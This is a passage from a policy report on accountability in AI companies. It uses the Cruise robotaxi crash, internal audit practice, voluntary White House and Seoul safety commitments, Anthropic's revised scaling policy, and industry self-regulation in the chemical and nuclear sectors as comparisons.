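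Luu argues that the behaviour the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies would have been. This is one engineer's impression, but AI developers recruit from the same industry, and few of them have had to report accidents to a safety regulator.

### The consequences

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles for a software fix. Vogt resigned, and within weeks the company laid off 900 workers, according to Fortune (2024). In December it dismissed executives including the chief operating officer, the chief legal officer and the head of government affairs (Axios, *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations*, 2023). In all, 11 people involved in the briefings left, though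 most of the 900 workers laid off probably had no part in them.

Cruise's fines were small. The CPUC fined it the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, or $112,500 in total (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA. Together these come to about a quarter of what it paid the injured woman, which SFist (2024) put at $8 million. SFist also reported that the CPUC had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

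NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, fined Cruise. For two years, Cruise also had to report on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements, including any results that would require it to scale back. It also had to meet the regulator every 90 days, with GM's representatives present. Cruise checked its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

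Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than any fine, because it could not run its business in California without the permit. GM cited cost and competition when it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so the crash was not the only reason. *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) reports that GM's product chief still expects the company's work on private cars to lead back to robotaxis.

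### What Cruise lacked

Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". More than 200 people passed through the emergency chat and calls, but none was responsible for making sure every regulator learned every important fact. Different staff attended different meetings, and some first saw the dragging when they played the video to officials. A company needs a named person responsible for each serious risk, including the risk of misinforming a regulator, who cannot delegate that responsibility to junior staff such as a paralegal.

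Someone also needs authority to stop the product. At midday on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Their argument had some merit, since this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But they were also responsible for a business that GM hoped would earn $1 billion a year by 2025. A safety officer with the power to ground the cars could have judged the question without that pressure. The same applies when an AI developer decides whether to release or withdraw a model.

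If executives overrule a safety officer, the board should hear about it directly. Cruise largely ran itself despite GM's stake, and its written reports improved only when GM started asking questions. If the board had received a report earlier, GM might have asked those questions weeks sooner.

Investigators used Cruise's chat messages to reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute, but they could not establish which video the DMV had seen or which employees had opened the photographs from the scene. A short log of what Cruise told each regulator, and who approved it, would have settled the first question and might have made the omission obvious at the time.

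Finally, somebody must be responsible for correcting the company's earlier statements. Any of the leaders at the engineers' midday presentation could have called NHTSA and the DMV afterward to explain what the morning's briefings had left out, but nobody did, and the crisis team disbanded that evening. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a small regulatory team report to the chief executive, with board oversight, and that a lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report.

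### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide these jobs according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. In the first line, the people who build and run the product manage its risks day to day. In the second, specialists in risk, security or compliance advise the builders and challenge them. In the third, internal auditors check whether the other two lines are doing their work, and report to the board instead of to the executives they are checking.

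At an AI developer, the team training a model might test whether it can help with cyberattacks. A separate safety team would decide whether those tests were good enough. Internal auditors would later check that the tests took place before release and that any objections from the safety team reached the people deciding whether to release the model.

Cruise's first line worked fairly well, since an engineer spotted the dragging before dawn and told his colleagues. The lawyers and government affairs staff who should have passed the information on did not. An internal auditor could not have fixed that overnight, but might have noticed months earlier that a paralegal could update federal crash reports without anyone checking them.

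### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describes the best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from within a company. The auditors work for the company but not on the product, and they examine it before release, when changes are cheaper and nobody outside has been hurt. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

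1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply. For the photo booth, they might ask whether it will work equally well for customers of every age and skin colour.
2. Mapping. They work out who is building the system and who will be affected by it, and interview staff about how decisions really get made. They also start a list of the ways in which it could fail, a method they borrow from aerospace and other safety-critical engineering.
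3. Collecting documents. They gather the records that the product team should have kept, such as descriptions of the training data and a model card. A missing document is itself a finding, because it may mean that nobody did the work.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is. The booth's auditors would compare how often it missed the smiles of different groups.
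5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree with the product team on what to fix, and write a report that also records how the design developed. If the remaining risk is too high, the company should not release the product.

The procedure would suit a photo booth better than a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list all of a chatbot's uses in advance. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. These auditors can see code and records that the company would never show an outsider, but management can ignore their findings, and the public may never find out.

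### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

The procedure covers one product at a time. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2025), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues for a permanent team that checks the whole company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Frontier models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and a developer may be unable to undo the harm after release. Directors hear about these risks mainly from executives who want to release the model. An audit team could give directors a second opinion, find safety practices that don't work, and take reports from worried staff.

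Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down and that senior managers can capture the auditors. Internal audit also depends on finding people who can recognise bad safety practices in a field with few established good ones. These problems are reasons to give the board control over the auditors' appointment and budget, but only weak reasons not to have auditors.

A more basic worry is that companies will do the paperwork and little else. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how much to spend on reducing harm and how easy to make its product to check. The vendor makes the product just easy enough to check to win customers. Its spending on reducing harm depends on how likely anyone is to prove that the product caused harm. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 37 per cent when customers cannot easily switch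 vendors and nobody has independent audit rights. Easier switching cuts it to 27 per cent, and adding strong audit rights cuts it to zero.

The numbers are illustrative, so only the direction of the effect is meaningful. It suggests that internal auditors will achieve more when outsiders can check their findings, as the external audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues would allow.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

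Each of these companies has written and published a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The table gives the arrangements in the 2025 versions. The companies revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
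| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule them | The two must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first, but the policy gives neither an explicit veto | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | The framework names nobody outside management |
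| Who checks | Outside reviewers, about once a year, on whether the company followed its procedures | The Safety Advisory Group, with outside testers in some cases | The same internal bodies, with outside testers in some cases |

Anthropic assigns responsibility most clearly, because one named officer must approve a release and receives staff reports of broken rules. In 2025 that officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so the same person helped to build the models and judged whether they were safe enough. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can appoint a majority of the board, which gives it a lot of influence over time but little over an imminent release.

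OpenAI's framework provides the most explicit power to overrule management. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not an OpenAI executive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep the committee's authority to halt releases. A state attorney general could therefore intervene if OpenAI broke the agreement, which is unusual for an internal safety rule. Google DeepMind spreads responsibility across councils, and an outsider cannot tell from its framework who would answer for a bad decision.

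None of the three frameworks sets up the kind of audit team Schuett proposes, and all three describe only what should happen. Cruise also had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". The 2026 breach at Hugging Face later tested OpenAI's arrangements in a similar way.

### Whistleblowers

When all these arrangements fail, an employee may still tell somebody outside the company. AI companies have sometimes made that difficult. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

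California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate.

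If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. This creates the direct channel to the board that Cruise lacked, at least for the dangers the law covers.

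The whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, advisers and most other staff. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The law's defenders can reply that California already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, and that SB 53 adds protection for some employees who report dangers that may be legal. A narrow definition of who is covered also limits how many people can disclose sensitive details about a model. But the new law does not protect contractors or engineers outside the safety team who find a lawful but dangerous practice.

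At Cruise, the person who photographed the trail of blood was a contractor, and so were the remote operators who may have noticed the car moving with the woman underneath. People in similar jobs at an AI developer, such as outside testers or workers who review a chatbot's conversations, could well be the first to see a problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

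## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far they were kept

An employee who reports an unsafe practice has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised to avoid it. In 2023 the United States had no federal law on the safety of advanced AI models, so the Biden administration asked developers for voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven that agreed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

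The 16 companies each made the same eight commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on how well its public documents showed that it had kept them.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities and other faults | 35% |
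| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what each model can do, its limits, and its suitable and unsuitable uses | 64% |
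| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand AI | 35% |

The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Read literally, both versions exempted everything the companies were already selling. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

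The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for monitoring them. It could ask a company for an explanation, but the company had not agreed to give one.

### How a company earned its score

The White House's three-page text did not specify how much a company had to do to keep a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the text's own wording, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company scored one point if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It scored zero if the researchers found too little evidence or none.

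The assessment produced 480 scores. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and settled the rest with their co-authors. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside tests.

The security of model weights has three indicators. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI on them as follows:

1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? General cloud security does not count. OpenAI had described research environments built to protect its models, so it scored one.
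2. Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders? The researchers found no evidence of one, so OpenAI scored zero.
3. Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? Limits on access to data or code do not count. OpenAI had described software that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights, so it scored one.

OpenAI scored two points out of three, or 67 per cent, for this commitment. Anthropic got the same score with a different pair of points. It mentioned an insider-risk programme, but its description of access controls did not specifically mention model weights. Anthropic may well have restricted access to them, and one more sentence in its security policy would probably have earned the point.

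Microsoft also scored 67 per cent on weight security, Amazon and Google scored 33 per cent, and the other 11 companies scored zero. The average was 17 per cent. The 11 include Palantir, which does not develop frontier models. In their detailed tables, Wang and colleagues instead gave Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23 per cent.

The same practice matters more for provenance, where companies that make no audio or image models still got full marks. Excluding them lowers the average from 92 per cent to 84 for the remaining eight companies, still the highest for any commitment. Many of these eight had joined an industry group that sets a common labelling standard, which gave them a ready-made way to comply.

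### Who did well

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and had the highest overall score, 83.3 per cent. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents. The average was 53.3 per cent in the published results and 54 per cent in the paper's abstract.

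Every indicator counts equally towards the overall score, however hard it is to meet. All 16 companies scored a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

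The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Membership itself earned a company points on two indicators about sharing information, but two points out of 30 are worth less than seven percentage points and explain only a small part of the gap. The members are also the companies most involved in building frontier models, the main subject of the commitments. Some commitments made little sense for the other companies, as Palantir's score for weight security illustrates.

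Vague wording also helped some companies. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta got credit for this by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They doubt whether commitments this broad mean much.

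### Silence or inaction?

The study's main limitation is that a zero can mean a company did nothing or only that it published nothing. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. A company might withhold details of how it guards its weights to avoid helping thieves, or might have given a government information that it was not free to make public. So the 17 per cent average does not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

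Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that a company that makes a public promise should also publish evidence of how it keeps that promise, in a form others can check. Otherwise the promise provides no accountability. One of the White House's stated aims was to earn the public's trust, and companies can't do that if they don't disclose how they comply. They also note that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

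The reply is convincing about accountability, since a company that complies in silence has not explained its conduct to anyone. But the scores still don't measure safety. A government that wanted to know whether the weights were safe would have to send inspectors or auditors.

High scores can overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because they rely on the company's own account. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based largely on what it published about its o1 model. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

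The two assessments even disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults, covered its models. Wang and colleagues said it did. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the scheme excluded problems with the models. He added that the commitment was so loosely worded that a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied with it.

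The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because many companies may already have been testing their models and publishing the models' limits. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices. They suggest that companies should report, six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and what they would not have done otherwise. Anthropic has a web page that matches its actions to each of its commitments, which is a good start, though the company itself decides which actions count.

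### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, bringing the total to 20. Most of the White House commitments were to carry out tasks such as testing or reporting, whereas in Seoul each company promised to write and publish its own safety framework, including when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

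*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main terms. A company must assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

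That is a much stronger promise than any in the White House text, but the company chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* also include a section on accountability, which calls for internal governance with assigned roles and resources. This would help with the kind of confusion about responsibility that Cruise had, but it makes staff accountable to the company without making the company accountable to anyone else. A separate section calls for appropriate transparency towards outsiders, including governments.

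Publishing a framework is the part of the promise that is easiest for an outsider to check, and by November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not done so. They included all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 companies that had, including Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. The total was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

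A published framework can also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks would have scored 51 per cent, so most could do far better without developing new practices.

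These grades cover what the companies wrote, and it is harder to find out whether they acted on it. Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The evidence about conduct is mostly anecdotal. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from 2025, recounts that Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and that the Financial Times had reported a cut in OpenAI's safety testing from months to days. Neither example shows that a company crossed one of its own thresholds, but both suggest that commercial deadlines were interfering with the work that the thresholds depend on.

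### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many others followed its design. The policy relied on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and release.

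On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. But it moved several stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to promote but does not promise to follow alone. One of them is security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights. Companies had disclosed less about weight security than about any other White House commitment, and it is among the most expensive to improve.

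#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a statement published the same day. The company had expected the thresholds to be clear, but its models came close to some without definitely crossing them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

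Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The next set of protections might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

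The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

Anthropic promised two kinds of document in place of the old commitments. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, on which the company will grade itself. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it decided to go ahead. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparing its models' risks with those of other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

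#### The critics' objections

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The promise to pause had never been absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and from the second version on, a footnote let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct them.

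Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, but a report that admits a high risk and defends the release will attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that if competition is really the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds every company.

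The new documents depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. The company sets the goals, grades its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model meets the policy's very demanding definition of "highly capable" and the report is heavily redacted. Anthropic says few organisations are equipped to do wider reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to hire such organisations would help to create them.

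Williams and Freund still came to view the change fairly favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would use a footnote to get out of. That is reasonable if those were the only choices, but Anthropic could have dropped the automatic pause and still bound itself more tightly, for example by requiring the board to approve every release above a certain level of ability, as Williams and Freund suggest.

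Anthropic did not need outside approval for the new policy and has continued to revise it, reaching version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, and the company publishes each version with the changes marked. However, an auditor who checks Anthropic against its policy has to establish which version applied on the day of a decision. California's SB 53 and similar laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but those developers still write most of the contents.

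#### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news.

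The decision weakens the argument that no company can afford to slow down alone, though one day's share price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. It also shows that a company may act cautiously without a written commitment. But Anthropic chose when to pause and can decide when to resume, and a customer or regulator who thinks it has resumed too early cannot point to a broken promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, also proposed principles for legislation, which could bind Anthropic's competitors as well.

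## Industry codes with a longer record in chemicals, nuclear power and disinformation

AI developers made their first joint safety promises in 2023, so researchers have had little time to find out whether they reduce harm. Some other industries have had codes for longer. After an accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. American chemical companies have shared a safety code since 1989, and the largest online platforms signed a European code against disinformation in 2018.

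### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The American companies were worried about their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the careful ones.

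Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that using less office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code but had never done so.

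King and Lenox could test the code because American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases. They collected the 1987 to 1996 reports of 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these companies were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of food colouring would not count the same as a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon. They based the weights on the size of spill that legally requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated, for each year and each branch of the industry, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was its actual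 releases minus its expected releases, and the plant improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members, while members improved at about the same pace as before.

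The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the code did not help. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test used only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

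#### Free riding

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A company that joined benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not it spent anything on cleaner plants. Polluters had the most to gain, because membership made them harder to distinguish from other companies. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) lists the resulting problems as adverse selection (the wrong companies join), moral hazard (members make less effort after joining) and free riding on the efforts of others.

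The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. Regulators may also have eased their scrutiny of members. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members. Planned inspections are those not triggered by an accident or complaint, and they are the most likely to find a problem before anyone gets hurt.

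The programme appears to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Because safer companies might have been more likely to join, they based this estimate on regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but, they assumed, had no effect on accidents. That assumption is debatable, since a company under pressure over pollution might also make repairs that prevent accidents. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, they still found a reduction, but it was less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

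The two sets of results can both be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine releases do the company little harm. A code without penalties may work reasonably well where companies already have a strong reason to be careful.

#### Outside certification

The programme's managers replied to Lenox's research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would include third-party checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to have an outside auditor certify its management system.

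Third-party certification, an obvious remedy for free riding, seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result proves that the effect was zero. The accident study also doesn't contradict Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, because it measured the effect of adding certification, not the earlier effect of membership.

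The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A company with modest goals could therefore pass if its paperwork was in order.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American electricity companies with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO has no legal authority over the companies, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plants and can close them.

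In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods while considering whether oil companies should copy them. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching people work, and up to two more writing the report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

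INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the companies' chief executives, 26 of them at the time, in a private room and read out every grade. The chief executive of a plant graded 4 had to explain the result on the spot. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, although no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner INPO congratulated the plants graded 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

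INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors had found widespread safety problems from 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and wrote sharper letters. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

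#### Why the companies took it seriously

The outcome at Peach Bottom depended on the NRC, since INPO could not have closed the plant itself. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems, so a company that ignores INPO's inspectors risks intervention by an agency with legal powers. King and Lenox describe this threat as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from the political scientist Joseph Rees. Responsible Care had no similar threat of government action behind it.

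Bad grades also cost money. The companies insure their plants through an insurer they own together, which can look at INPO's grades but not copy them, and which charges plants with better grades less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. Plants with good grades also tend to have fewer interruptions. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

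The companies also had reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Three Mile Island had shown that one bad operator could turn the public against all of them, and NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as their motive for supporting INPO. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every other operator to contribute if claims from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a later report with the same main title, put the limit on this contribution in 2004 at $95.8 million for each plant a company owned.

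The group was also small enough to manage. Regulation limited competition between the companies, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers.

#### How good is the evidence?

Most accounts of INPO's success derive from Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and got closer to a secretive organisation than anyone had before, but interviewees who helped to build the system may be inclined to think well of it. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Plants became more reliable, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, but the NRC was also tightening its own rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody has shown how much.

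The system also failed to prevent a serious near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the top of the reactor. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that INPO, in a confidential analysis, blamed the owner for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. The public learned this only because someone leaked the document to the New York Times. The official regulator did no better. It had put Davis-Besse in its top category just before the discovery, according to StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed nuclear safety.

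Confidentiality helps to explain both INPO's strength and its main weakness. James Ellis, its former president, lists it among the reasons the model works, presumably because plant managers speak more frankly when the results stay private. But people who live near a plant cannot see its grade. Operators answer to their peers, their insurer and, in bad cases, the NRC, but INPO does not make them answer to the public.

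The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho found that of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of these companies are start-ups that have never built a reactor, and some see INPO as more red tape. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under a strict regulator, so it is risky to treat it as a replacement for one.

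### The EU's disinformation code

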